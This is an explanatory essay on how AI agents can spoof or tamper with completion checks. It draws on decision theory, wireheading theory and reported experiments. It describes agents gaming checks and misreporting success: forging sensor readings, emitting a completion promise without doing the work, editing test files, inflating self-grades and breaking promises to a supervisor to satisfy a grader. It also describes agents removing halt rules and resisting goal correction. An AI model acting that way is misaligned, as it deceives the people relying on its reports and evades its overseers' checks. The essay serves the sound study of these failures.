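# Spoofing and tampering with the completion checks that make an AI agent certain it has succeeded

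## What is a completion check, and why let one make an agent certain?

A completion check is a fixed test whose pass counts as proof that an AI agent has achieved its goal. An agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal, and it can use the check to decide when to stop. A coding agent may stop when a suite of tests passes, and a delivery robot when a camera shows that the parcel has arrived. One proposal would also make the agent certain of success once the check passes. This answers the old question of whether a machine built to achieve one goal would ever stop checking that it had done so. It also makes the check worth attacking, since anyone who can produce a pass can make the agent certain it has succeeded, and the agent itself is often well placed to produce one.

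### The agent with 32 paperclips

In a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) illustrates the puzzle with an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. The agent maximises expected utility, which means it scores each possible outcome by how well the outcome meets the goal, weights the scores by their probabilities, and picks the action with the highest total. After making the paperclips, it could use spare resources to verify that there are 32 and that they meet the specification, and correct any fault it finds. It could then run further batches of tests. Each batch adds much less expected utility than the one before, but the agent keeps testing, and acquiring the means to test, as long as no other action has a higher expected utility.

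Bostrom was concerned that a goal that sounds modest can still give an agent a reason to gather ever more computers, instruments and materials, because it can use them all to check whether it has succeeded. He returned to the case in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), with a million paperclips instead of 32, and explained that some doubt always remains because the agent may have hallucinated the paperclips or have false memories of making them. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group post on that chapter, concludes that once an agent with a goal of ten paperclips has apparently made them, trying to become more certain always has more value than doing nothing.

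The argument needs two conditions, both in the footnote: further checking must use up nothing that matters to the agent, and the agent must have nothing better to do. People usually stop checking because they have other things to do. A deadline would also help, since a goal of making 32 paperclips by noon leaves nothing to correct at one o'clock. An obvious reply to Bostrom is therefore to penalize the agent for checking. One commenter under the reading-group post proposed limits on computing cycles, space and energy, along with a tolerance for some uncertainty, but conceded that Bostrom considers very similar limits and still finds such an agent extremely hard to constrain. The limits have to cover everything the agent might use, including any other machines it puts to work, and almost any penalty may be small to an agent with vast resources.

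### Why more evidence never gets to 1

The puzzle turns on a fact about probability. A credence is the probability that an agent gives to a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Bayes's rule fixes how a credence should move when evidence comes in, and the arithmetic is easiest in odds:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

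Suppose a robot has to put a parcel in locker 14, and a camera looks into the locker. The robot has just let go of the parcel, and its credence that the parcel is inside is 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. The camera reports a parcel 99% of the time when one is there and 1% of the time when none is. A positive report therefore multiplies the odds by 99, to 891 to 1, which raises the credence to about 0.9989. A second, independent positive report raises it to about 0.99999, and a third leaves a doubt of roughly one in 8.7 million. Each report shrinks the doubt by a factor of about a hundred, but the doubt never reaches zero.

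To get to exactly 1 in one step, the robot would need a multiplier of infinity, which means evidence that could not possibly have turned up if the parcel were somewhere else. Ordinary evidence is never that good, because glare on the lens or a similar box left by the last customer could produce the same report. A commenter on *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, a post on the forum LessWrong that starts from Bostrom's footnote, wrote that a finite amount of information cannot move a Bayesian reasoner from a credence strictly between 0 and 1 to either end. Another added that the problem also applies to pure calculation. A machine told to compute pi to ten decimal places could keep checking its arithmetic, because it might have made a mistake.

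(A real program can get to 1 by accident. With the usual 64-bit numbers, the robot's credence would round to exactly 1 at the eighth positive report. That is a quirk of storage, and a program that stored the logarithm of the odds would escape it.)

It also matters whether the checks are independent. If the robot suspects that its camera has frozen on an old picture, looking through it again won't settle the doubt. The robot needs a different instrument, such as a scale under the locker or a second camera, so checking leads it to acquire more equipment.

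The same numbers show why the agent keeps checking. Let success be worth 1 and failure 0, let *c* be the robot's credence in success, and let *r* be the chance that one more check would catch a failure and let the robot repair it. One more check then raises the expected utility by (1 − *c*) × *r*. At a credence of 0.99999 and *r* of one half, the gain is 0.000005. The robot stops if another check would lose more utility than that, but if checking loses none, the robot keeps checking at every credence below 1.

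Commenters on *A Little Puzzle about Termination* disagreed about whether a sensible machine would behave like this. One argued that after a few good pictures of the table, the main remaining doubt would be whether the objects are what the user meant by paperclips, and that any half-decent program would then ask the user. The reply was that it would ask the user and do other things too, since something could always raise its confidence a little further. The reply seems right for a strict maximiser with no penalty for further checks, but that leaves open how many real systems are strict maximisers.

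### The certainty rule

If the trouble is that *c* never reaches 1, a designer can put it there. A certainty rule is a design rule that sets the agent's credence in success to 1 when the completion check passes. It is meant to work like this:

1. Before the work begins, the designer fixes a test. For the robot, the test is that the camera's software reports a parcel in locker 14.
2. The robot does the work and the camera looks.
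3. If the camera reports a parcel, the robot's credence that it has delivered the parcel becomes exactly 1.
4. The gain from one more check is (1 − 1) × *r*, which is zero.
5. With nothing left to gain, the robot enters its stopping state, the condition in which it ends its pursuit of the goal.

Step 4 is standard decision theory, and Bostrom states the principle in another footnote of the same paper. The value of information is how much better an agent can expect to do by deciding with it than without it, so information that will never change a decision has no value. An agent that is certain of success has no decision about the parcel left for information to change.

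Step 5 depends on two further conditions. First, the agent needs a reason to stop. An agent that is certain gains nothing by looking in the locker again, but if looking carries no penalty, it is indifferent between looking and stopping. The designer has to add a tiny penalty for looking, or a rule that breaks ties in favour of stopping. Second, the goal must be something an agent can finish. "The parcel has been in locker 14 today" stays true once it is true, but "The parcel is safe in locker 14" could become false tonight, so a robot that is entirely certain of it this afternoon would still have a reason to stand guard.

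The designer has told the robot that a pass is impossible unless the parcel is in the locker. In Bayes's rule, this makes the denominator zero and the multiplier infinite, so the robot's credence goes to 1. But the camera's actual error rate was 1%, so this design gives the robot a false belief about its own instrument. A design that simply overwrites the credence at the moment of the pass instead gives the robot a belief that its evidence does not support. The two designs differ in what the robot expects of a pass beforehand, which matters once it can plan ahead. Under either design, Bayes's rule cannot lower the credence from 1, whatever the robot sees later.

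### The plainer alternative: a halt rule

Why change an agent's beliefs, when a programmer could write a halt rule such as "if the credence in success exceeds *p*, terminate"? This rule stops the agent without changing what it believes. The robot might stop at a credence of 0.999 and still believe, correctly, that there is one chance in a thousand that the locker is empty.

*A Little Puzzle about Termination* asks whether such a rule can work. It considers redefining the goal as achieving G with probability *p*, then raises the worry that the machine could never be fully certain that it was *p* certain, so it would start checking that, and so on upwards. The paper's solution is that the regress never has to start, because the agent only needs to be *p* certain to halt and doesn't need to know that it is. A thermostat turns off the heating at 20 degrees without checking whether its thermometer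 is reliable, and a line of code that compares two numbers can do the same.

The commenters then found a practical problem with the halt rule. One of them wrote that it would work for a simple program that does not know the line is there. An agent that knows about the line but cannot rewrite itself might still do its best until the line takes effect, or might look for ways around it, as people do with their own known weaknesses. An agent that can rewrite its own code will probably remove the line, because it calculates that another check is still worth something and the line prevents it. Another commenter sketched a milder design, in which the agent picks at random among all the actions that would bring its credence above *p*, perhaps with a preference for doing nothing. This design has a similar weakness, because the agent has a reason to turn itself into a full maximiser whenever its credence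 is below *p*.

A designer could instead write the threshold into the goal, so that the agent aims for a credence above *p*. The first commenter raises the objection most relevant to completion checks, which is that such an agent wants its credence to be high, and this can conflict with its need for accurate beliefs. It also becomes vulnerable to wireheading, the forum's word for manipulating its own internal signal of success while leaving the world as it was.

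The case for the certainty rule is that it removes a conflict between the agent's calculation and its code. Under a halt rule, the agent must stop even though it calculates that one more check would be worthwhile, and a capable agent may find a way around the rule. Under a certainty rule, once the check has passed, the agent calculates that another would be worth nothing, so it has no prohibition to work around.

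The drawback of the certainty rule is that it relies on a single signal, so a forged camera report is enough to make the robot certain it has succeeded. Under a halt rule, the robot draws on everything it knows. The forged report raises its credence in success only as far as it trusts cameras, and seeing the parcel still on the floor lowers that credence again.

### How a pass can go wrong

Here, the camera and its software are the verifier, the program or model that carries out the completion check. Suppose its criterion is "a parcel is visible in locker 14".

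A false pass occurs when the check passes but the agent has not achieved the goal. This can happen without an attacker, for example if the parcel slides out as the door closes and the software classifies a shadow as a box. A missed pass occurs when the agent has achieved the goal but the check does not pass. If the parcel is in the locker but the lens has fogged over, the robot carries on with a job it has already done.

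Other errors are caused deliberately, by spoofing or tampering. Spoofing means getting a pass accepted by giving false information to an unaltered check, or by forging its result. The robot could show the camera a photograph of a parcel in a locker, or send its own controller a message in the camera's format that reads "pass". Tampering means altering the check, its pass criterion, or the rule the agent uses to interpret its result. The robot could retrain the software to accept an empty locker, or edit its own code so that "fail" counts as "pass". The difference between the two is sometimes small. Swapping the number plates on lockers 14 and 15 is spoofing, because the camera and its criterion are unchanged and the false information is in the scene. Changing the criterion to "locker 15" is tampering. An outsider could do any of this as easily as the robot.

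Gaming, by contrast, means satisfying an unaltered check with true inputs while missing what its designer wanted. Suppose the robot picks up the nearest parcel, which belongs to someone else, and puts it in locker 14. This meets the criterion, which requires only that a parcel be visible there. The fault is in the criterion, which should have specified whose parcel it was.

Trail of Bits' *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that any outcome one defines can be satisfied in unintended ways, and that the model is often the first to spot the easy ones. The security company's agent tended to skip parts of a codebase even when explicitly told to read all of it, so its engineers built a tool that records which lines the agent has read. Before a run, they also have the model list ways a lazy successor might meet the goal, and then revise the criteria.

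Spoofing, tampering and gaming are ways of getting a pass, while a "false pass" is one that doesn't match the facts. An agent can therefore spoof a check and still get a true pass. For example, a robot that has delivered the parcel might find the lens fogged and hold up a photograph.

### Three working relatives in coding agents

Several coding agents now have a feature that keeps them working on a task until some check passes. These features resemble the certainty rule in that a pass ends the work, but they are closer to the halt rule because they only stop a process and don't set a credence to 1. A language model has no labelled slot that holds its credence in success, so it is unclear where a programmer would write the number, and a model that has just finished a task may well express doubts about it if the user asks. The features are useful here because they show, in working software,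 who decides that the job is done and on what evidence.

The simplest is the Ralph loop, named after a persistent child in *The Simpsons*. DreamHost's *The Ralph Wiggum Loop, From First Principles* traces it to an example that the programmer Geoffrey Huntley shared in July 2025. By late 2025 Anthropic had turned the technique into an official plugin for its coding agent, Claude Code. Huntley's version, as Anthropic's *Ralph Wiggum Plugin* quotes him, is "a Bash loop", a very short shell script that repeatedly feeds an agent the same prompt. The plugin does this inside a single session. According to Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, a stop hook (code that runs when the agent tries to finish) intercepts the exit and feeds the prompt in again, leaving all the changed files in place. The loop ends when Claude outputs a "completion promise", such as the word DONE, or after a maximum number of rounds.

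DreamHost describes the method as checking the output against "something that can't lie", such as a test or a type checker. The plugin's own check is weaker, because it only compares strings and the agent supplies the string. If Claude writes DONE, the hook accepts it whether or not Claude has run any tests. Only an instruction keeps the agent from exiting early. The LessWrong post *Ralph-wiggum is Bad and Anthropic Should Fix It* quotes this instruction, which says that the agent must not output a false promise even if it believes that it is stuck or that the task is impossible. The post objects to how this treats the model, and reports that Claude Opus 4.5 called the wording a "weaponization of its commitment to honesty". That is also a fair description of the engineering, since the check is exactly as reliable as the agent's honesty and judgement. Whether present agents fake such checks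 has to be determined by experiment.

Claude Code's newer /goal command has a second model, not the one doing the work, decide whether the goal has been met. The user types a condition, for example that all tests in a certain folder pass. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that after each turn, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a smaller model, by default one from the Haiku family. The second model returns one of three verdicts with a short reason. "Not yet met" starts another turn, with the reason as guidance. "Met" clears the goal and records it as achieved. "Impossible" also clears the goal but records a failure, so the agent can stop working on a hopeless task without claiming success. The goal also ends if the user clears it, or if a turn fails on an error that only the user can fix, such as an exhausted credit balance. If the agent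 goes several turns without using a tool, the loop stops with the goal still set.

The second model runs no commands and opens no files. It sees only the transcript, the running record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. Anthropic discloses this and advises users to choose a condition that Claude's own output can demonstrate, to name the proof they expect (such as a particular test command that exits without an error), and to state what must not change along the way, such as the other test files. In the parcel example, the camera now points at the robot's logbook instead of the locker. Some of the transcript is hard evidence, because a test command prints its own results, but the rest is the agent's account of what it did. Even a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" depends on the transcript, because Claude reports its progress against the clause and the second model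 judges from that report. A user who wants a check that does not depend on the transcript can write a separate stop hook that runs a script.

In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the agent doing the work also decides when it is finished. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, noted the feature's arrival on 30 April 2026 and called it OpenAI's own version of the Ralph loop. The Japanese technology site gihyo.jp (2026) reported that it left its experimental stage on 21 May. OpenAI's *Prompting* explains that the text of the goal serves as both the opening prompt and the criteria Codex uses to decide whether the task is complete. According to OpenAI's *Follow a goal*, Codex stops when it is "confident it has reached the stopping condition", which is nearly the halt rule but without a value for *p*.

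The model marks a goal complete by calling a tool. In *Codex /goal Implementation*, a reading of the source code, patleeman (2026) found that the goal is a database row with a status such as active, paused or complete. The model could create a goal and mark it complete, but only the user and the system could pause or resume it. According to the tool's description, which the Chinese developer site CSDN reproduces, the model may also declare a goal blocked, but only after the same obstacle has recurred for at least three consecutive turns. It may choose "complete" only when it has achieved the objective and no required work remains.

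Before the model does so, it must carry out what *Goal Mode in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) calls a completion audit. It must turn the objective into concrete deliverables, make a checklist that maps each requirement to a piece of evidence, and inspect that evidence. Passing tests are not enough if the objective requires more than the tests cover. This standard is stricter than checking for a magic word and is meant to prevent gaming, but the model that did the work also does the audit.

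Under the audit's wording, the model must count uncertainty as failure and keep verifying. An agent that took this literally and was never certain would keep checking indefinitely, like Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips. Codex evidently applies a looser standard of certainty than Bostrom's. The user can also set a token budget, which caps the amount of text the model may process, a limit the paperclip agent lacked. When the budget runs out, the goal's status changes to "budget limited" and the automatic continuations end, even if the audit is unfinished.

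## When does an agent have a reason to fake the check?

Whether an agent that could fake a pass has a reason to do so depends on how it scores its plans. A robot that scores them by how sure it will be afterwards that it has succeeded may gain a lot from forging a camera report, while one that scores them by where the parcel ends up gains nothing. Under the certainty rule, however, even a robot that cares only about the parcel may forge the report, because it trusts the camera so completely that it believes the forgery will deliver the parcel.

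### Carrying the parcel or holding up a photograph

Suppose the robot has two plans. It can carry the parcel to locker 14, which succeeds with probability 0.9 and uses time and battery worth 0.3, on a scale where a delivered parcel is worth 1. Or it can leave the parcel on the floor and hold a photograph of a full locker up to the camera. This second plan uses time and battery worth 0.05 and passes the check with probability 0.95, but it never delivers the parcel. For simplicity, assume the camera makes no mistakes when the robot does the work honestly.

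The robot can score each plan by what it now expects to happen in the world:

- carrying: 0.9 × 1 − 0.3 = 0.60
- photograph: 0 × 1 − 0.05 = −0.05

Passing the check adds nothing to the score in these calculations, so a better forgery doesn't help. Even a photograph that took no effort to make and fooled the camera every time would score 0. If this robot had no chance of delivering honestly, it would do nothing rather than fake the check.

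It could instead score each plan by the credence it will have afterwards. Under the certainty rule a pass sets that credence to 1. Assume that a failed check leaves it at 0:

- carrying: 0.9 × 1 − 0.3 = 0.60
- photograph: 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 = 0.90

Faking now scores higher, and it would with any photograph that fooled the camera more than 65% of the time. The robot knows that the parcel will still be on the floor, but it also knows that the rule will make it certain the parcel has arrived, and it is maximising that later certainty. Few designers would ask for this outright, but an instruction to become as confident as possible that the parcel has arrived comes close, and so does a credence threshold written into the goal.

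The two scores differ only because of the certainty rule. A robot that updates by Bayes's rule alone gets the same answer from both, provided it remembers holding up the photograph. It then knows that the camera's report is no evidence of a delivery, so its credence in one stays at 0. More generally, a Bayesian's later credence, averaged over everything it might observe, equals its present credence. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate a version of this principle with a fridge. Deciding to look inside should not change anyone's belief about whether there is milk, although seeing the milk should. Faking the check is like looking into the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes. A rule that overwrites the credence breaks the equality. Before using the photograph, the robot assigns probability 0 to its delivering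 the parcel, yet expects its credence afterwards to average 0.95. A robot that could erase its memory of the photograph might break the equality too.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved related results about agents that can rewrite their own goals. Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns a reward for winning. The interface has a bug. By typing a certain command, the agent can replace its utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes, with one that returns the top score whatever happens on the board. What it does next depends on how it values the future:

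- A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. It types the command, because every future then gets the top score.
- An "ignorant" agent scores the future by its present utility function but does not foresee that the command will change how it plays. It is indifferent, and may damage itself by accident.
- A "realistic" agent also uses its present utility function and does foresee the change. It leaves the command alone, because afterwards it would no longer try to win.

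The robot that maximises its later credence resembles the hedonistic agent. A realistic robot instead has a reason to avoid false certainty, because if it is wrongly certain it won't go back for the parcel. It may also have a reason to delete the certainty rule before the check runs. Keeping the rule makes delivery less likely, because a false pass would stop the robot from repairing a failure. Unlike a halt rule, the certainty rule leaves the agent with nothing to work around, but only once the check has passed. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that a realistic agent resists changes to its goals even when its designers got the goals wrong and want to correct them.

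Their proof also has a gap, which they point out. It shows that a realistic agent won't change its own utility function, but not that the agent won't tamper with the function's inputs. If the utility function takes the reward from the chess program, the agent might still alter the program so that it reports wins.

### When the agent already trusts every pass

A designer can also build the certainty rule into the robot's initial beliefs, so that it believes any pass, however obtained, means the parcel is in the locker. This robot can still choose the photograph even if it cares only about the parcel and scores its plans by its current beliefs about what will happen.

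The reason is a constraint from probability theory. The chance that faking achieves the goal is at least the chance that it produces a pass and achieves the goal:

P(goal | faking) ≥ P(pass | faking) × P(goal | pass and faking)

The robot believes that every pass is true, so the last term is 1. That leaves

P(pass | faking) ≤ P(goal | faking)

The robot cannot believe that a photograph is more likely to pass the check than to deliver the parcel, because it considers a pass without a parcel impossible. The true probabilities are 0.95 for passing and 0 for delivery, so the robot must underestimate the first or overestimate the second.

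If the robot has watched the camera accept 95 out of 100 photographs, it must believe that holding up a photograph delivers the parcel with probability at least 0.95. Faking scores at least 0.90 and carrying scores 0.60, so the robot holds up a photograph. Asking about its intentions would reveal nothing wrong, because it intends to deliver the parcel. If it later notices the parcel on the floor, it has to suppose that someone took the parcel back out of the locker, or that this is a different parcel.

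If the robot's firm knowledge is instead about parcels, it is sure that a photograph does not move a parcel. It must then believe that the camera will reject every photograph. Faking scores −0.05, so the robot does the honest work. The designer wanted this behaviour, but it depends on a false belief about the camera. The robot would see no point in guarding the camera against a stranger with a photograph, and could not warn its owner that the trick works. If the camera accepted a stranger's photograph, the robot would conclude that the parcel had arrived.

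Beliefs between these extremes also satisfy the constraint. A robot that gave a photograph an even chance of passing and of delivering would score it at 0.45 and carry the parcel. As before, faking is the better choice only above 0.65.

Which error the robot makes depends partly on how the designer installs the belief. Suppose that beforehand the robot expects faking to lead to "the photograph passes and there is no parcel" with probability 0.949, "the photograph fails and there is no parcel" with probability 0.05, and "the photograph passes and there is a parcel" with probability 0.001, in case a colleague delivers one. The designer could remove the first possibility and rescale the other two. The robot would then give both a passing photograph and a parcel in the locker a probability of about 2% (0.001 ÷ 0.051), so it would carry the parcel. But if the designer moved the 0.949 to "the photograph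 passes and there is a parcel", both probabilities would become 0.95 and the robot would fake the photograph.

The rescaled robot stays honest only while it has no good evidence that forgeries work, so it may not stay honest if it learns from experience. Whenever it sees a photograph pass the check, it has to count that as a delivery. After enough of these, it will expect photographs to pass, and therefore expect that using one results in a delivery.

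| How the robot scores a plan | Carrying | Photograph | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By what it now expects of the world | 0.60 | −0.05 | carry |
| By its later credence, which a pass overwrites | 0.60 | 0.90 | fake |
| By what it now expects, trusting every pass, with good evidence that photographs pass | 0.60 | at least 0.90 | fake |
| By what it now expects, trusting every pass, and sure that photographs deliver nothing | 0.60 | −0.05 | carry |

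A real program need not be coherent. It might use one model to predict what the camera will report and another to interpret the report, with nothing to make the two agree. Everitt and Hutter analyse an agent built this way. It has one set of beliefs about which reward signal it will receive, and another about what the signal shows about the true value of a situation. Suppose that the signal can take three values and that the agent has no idea which chess positions count as wins. If it jams its sensor at the highest value, its predictive beliefs give that signal a probability of 1. Its beliefs about value give the position only a one-in-three chance of deserving it. Unless something forces the two to agree, the agent takes each signal at face value when it arrives. They prove that its plans then get the same scores as those of an agent that simply wants a high signal, so it jams the sensor.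 (The mismatch can also serve as a warning, which is the basis of their proposed remedy.)

The robot could fail in the same way. Its camera model predicts a 95% chance of a pass, its interpreter counts each pass as a delivery, and the photograph scores 0.90. The program can make this error without representing the claim that photographs deliver parcels.

### The delusion box

Sometimes an agent's goal is just to pass the check. A designer who cannot define "delivered" by the state of the world may define it by what the robot sees. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) worked out what such an agent does when it can control its own observations.

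Their agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every environment a computer program could produce. At each step the agent acts and the environment returns an observation. The goal-seeking variant receives a utility of 1 at the step when it reaches its goal and 0 at every other step, and it can reach the goal only once. A fixed function of its observations determines whether it has reached the goal. This function is a completion check, and the agent's utility depends only on passing it, so the agent has a reason to pass even without a certainty rule. Each step of delay halves the value of success, so the agent also prefers to succeed early.

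The delusion box sits between the environment and the agent's senses. Every action has two parts, one that affects the environment and one that is a program for the box. The program can replace the incoming observation with any observation the agent chooses, and using it to fool the check is spoofing. At first the box lets everything through unchanged. The agent does not initially know whether the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to assign the box's existence whatever probability their argument requires.

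Their Statement 2 is that the goal-seeking agent will use the box. The argument compares two plans. Let *f* be the number of observations in the shortest sequence that would satisfy the check, and let *h* be the number of steps honest work takes.

1. If the agent programs the box to show it that sequence, the plan is worth more than P(box) × 2^(−*f*).
2. If it does the work honestly, the plan is worth at most 2^(−*h*), whether or not there is a box.
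3. The agent therefore uses the box no later than when P(box) > 2^(*f* − *h*).

If a fake takes one step and honest work takes ten, the threshold is 2^(−9), or 1/512. An agent that believed the box had a 1-in-500 chance of existing would try it, giving up a certain success ten steps away.

The agent is this willing to deceive itself mostly because each step halves the value of success, which makes a success ten steps away worth less than a thousandth of an immediate one. Ring and Orseau do not try other discounts, but the same argument works with any. If success keeps 99% of its value at each step, the threshold is 0.99^9, or about 0.91, so the agent would have to be nearly sure of the box before using it. With no discount the threshold is 1, and even an agent certain of the box would gain nothing by preferring it.

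The result therefore depends on time pressure, and even a mild discount compounds over a long task. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the threshold falls to about 0.37 if honest work takes 100 steps, and to about 1 in 23,000 if it takes 1,000. A strict budget can have a similar effect, since an honest plan that exceeds it has no value to an agent whose only goal is to pass the check.

Doubt about the honest plan also lowers the threshold. Step 2 covers honest work that always succeeds. If it succeeds nine times in ten, the threshold is multiplied by 0.9, making it 0.9 with no discount and about 0.82 with the 0.99 discount over ten steps. Even an agent that doesn't discount future reward will use the box if it thinks the box is more likely to succeed than its own honest work.

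Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove that forging can beat honest work even without time pressure, though they assume a better forgery. In their model, the agent receives a reward at every step based on what it observes. One action, available in any situation, always produces the maximum reward of 1. Honest actions earn at most an average of *r*, which is below 1. Forging therefore beats honest work by at least 1 − *r* at every discount rate. If *r* is 0.9, the advantage is at least 0.1. The result depends on the assumption that the forgery never fails and carries no penalty, which an engineer could try to make false.

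Of the four kinds of agent that Ring and Orseau compare, only the knowledge-seeking agent doesn't constantly use the box that lets it rewrite its observations, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself. The goal-seeking agent has to replace what it sees to fake the check, so it can't see its surroundings, which is a drawback if anything there can harm it.

### Do trained agents want the pass?

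All these agents score plans by a rule that someone wrote down, whereas language-model agents get whatever aims they have from training. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts, and the training algorithm strengthens whatever in the network produced the high-scoring ones. This does not necessarily produce an agent that wants high scores and will fake them if it can.

Turner objects that this doesn't follow. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) summarises his argument as saying that "reward is not the optimization target" and instead shapes a collection of habits and motives that depend on the situation. When a robot is rewarded for picking up trash, training strengthens the circuits that recognised the trash and reached for it, without requiring the robot to think about reward. Selecting for high scores also selects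 for anything that always accompanied them. A delivery robot whose reward came from the camera's reports might therefore come to care about parcels in lockers and not about cameras. Such a robot would turn down the photograph, much as the realistic chess player leaves the command alone.

The objection is right that an agent trained on a signal need not have that signal as its goal, so none of the theorems above shows that a trained system will fake its checks. But a trained system could still come to fake them in two ways.

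An agent may learn to care about things that accompanied reward in training rather than about reward itself, and passing the check may be one of those things. A coding agent may never see its reward, but it does see the line reporting that all tests passed, and in training that line may come just before most of its rewards. Training could therefore produce an agent that cares more about passing tests than about working software. That agent has a reason to fake a test result even if it has no interest in reward.

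The objection also concerns what an agent wants, but an agent that trusts every pass goes wrong because of what it believes. A robot that only wants parcels to be delivered will still hold up the photograph if it believes that doing so gets them delivered.

Mallen and Shlegeris reply that the objection describes one of several sets of motives that fit the same training. Training rewards behaviour, so it cannot separate motives that lead to identical behaviour. They consider a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a second model. At least three kinds of agent could earn the maximum: one that wants reward or something closely tied to it, one that wants something else in the long run and earns reward in order to be deployed, and one with a patchwork of narrower motives that together produce the same behaviour. The patchwork is closest to what Turner describes,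 and they think it is more plausible if developers use only a few kinds of reward. Varied training favours a general motive, because the agent keeps meeting tasks for which it has no ready habit but can work out what would score well.

Developers want an agent to be motivated to write code that does what the user asked. Whenever a test is wrong, an agent with this motive gets less reward in training than one that aims to pass the test. The motive could still survive, since Mallen and Shlegeris do not expect training to reach the maximum reward. They think many current models finish training without learning certain kinds of cheating because they never happened to try them.

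*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a reason to take the reward-seeking agent seriously. Wanting reward is a simple goal that applies to every task and needs no further reasoning about why reward is useful. Some similar goals share these features but lead to different decisions about faking. An agent that wants reward on its current task would accept a forged pass even if its developers were sure to find out later, whereas one that wants to be deployed would refuse if discovery might prevent its deployment.

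The article discusses "honest tests", in which developers give a model real control over its own training inside a sealed container and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that wants reward should set it to the maximum if it believes the offer. Training against this behaviour may only teach the model to disbelieve such offers, so a model that leaves its reward alone in a test may still have a reason to fake a check elsewhere.

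The experiment by Africa and Ting shows that a model can learn to fake success with little training. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks. In one condition, the model graded its own answer and received the grade as its reward. When Llama summarised news stories this way, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With an outside grader, both were about 0.20. The incentive caused only part of the inflation, since self-grades on the summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not. Mistral also inflated its grades in arithmetic, but it still reached an accuracy of 0.75.

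This experiment doesn't rule out the objection, since 500 rounds of reward for high grades could simply build a habit of writing high grades. But a habit of reporting success fakes a completion check just as well as a desire for reward does.

A better test would change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenAI's o3 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Their definition of reward-seeking is narrow enough to meet Turner's point, because it covers only models whose behaviour depends on their beliefs about the grader, not models that earn high reward out of habit. They took checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) from a run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two versions of each checkpoint on thousands of invented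 memos, articles and other documents. One version was taught that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other was taught the reverse.

Both versions then faced a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish the job only by using it. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap also widened between the early and late checkpoints in a second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator. In one transcript, hand-picked by the researchers, the model recalled that leadership counts a broken commitment as a failure. It then considered whether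 the grader would pass an honest admission that it couldn't do the task, concluded that the unit tests would fail, and made the promise intending to break it.

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it had read any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewards completion did not make it more dishonest. The large change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. Still, a habit of finishing tasks would not explain why the model's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted, including when it had learned that its developers wanted the opposite.

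Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, and that had learned to pass by editing the test files. They measured whether the models would follow the grader's supposed preference on a harmless point of coding style. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points before that training and 86 after it. For the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The style preference had nothing to do with editing test files, so gpt-oss-120b, at least, seems to have also learned a general tendency to please the grader.

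The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model family, and most of the tasks were short. The invented documents may also have changed the models in unmeasured ways. The method also can't show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current models' misalignment as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to the pursuit of good scores.

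None of this shows that a model would overwrite its reward just to get a higher number, so the strictest form of Turner's objection still holds. But a completion check is vulnerable even without that motive. If an agent acts on what it thinks the verifier will accept, it has a reason to fake a pass whenever faking seems easier than doing the work and likely to succeed.

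## How does faking a completion check compare with reward tampering?

Faking a completion check is closely related to reward tampering, in which an agent improperly influences the process that computes its reward. Most of the tricks are the same. The main difference is that a reward-seeking agent wants its faked reward to keep coming, while an agent under the certainty rule needs only one false pass and then stops. An agent that fakes a completion check is therefore less likely to have a reason to gather resources afterwards. However, a faked stop is also harder to notice and correct, and the agent may do a lot of harm before it stops.

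### Two kinds of reward tampering

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, treat reward as the output of a physical process. A reward function, usually a program on a nearby computer, takes in information about the world from sensors and returns a number. Users may be able to update the program. The agent tries to maximise the sum of the numbers it receives, and the designer hopes this will make it do the intended task.

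An agent tampers with its reward function when it improperly influences the function's code, its output or the feedback used to train it. For example, some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves, and a capable agent could use this bug to set its own score. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports experiments in which language models rewrote their own reward functions, though at rates below 1% and after training on tasks that were progressively easier to game.

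An agent tampers with the function's inputs when it leaves the program alone but feeds it false information. One of the paper's hypothetical examples is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The car stops driving because the bug makes it appear to be at its destination, so it has in effect spoofed a completion check.

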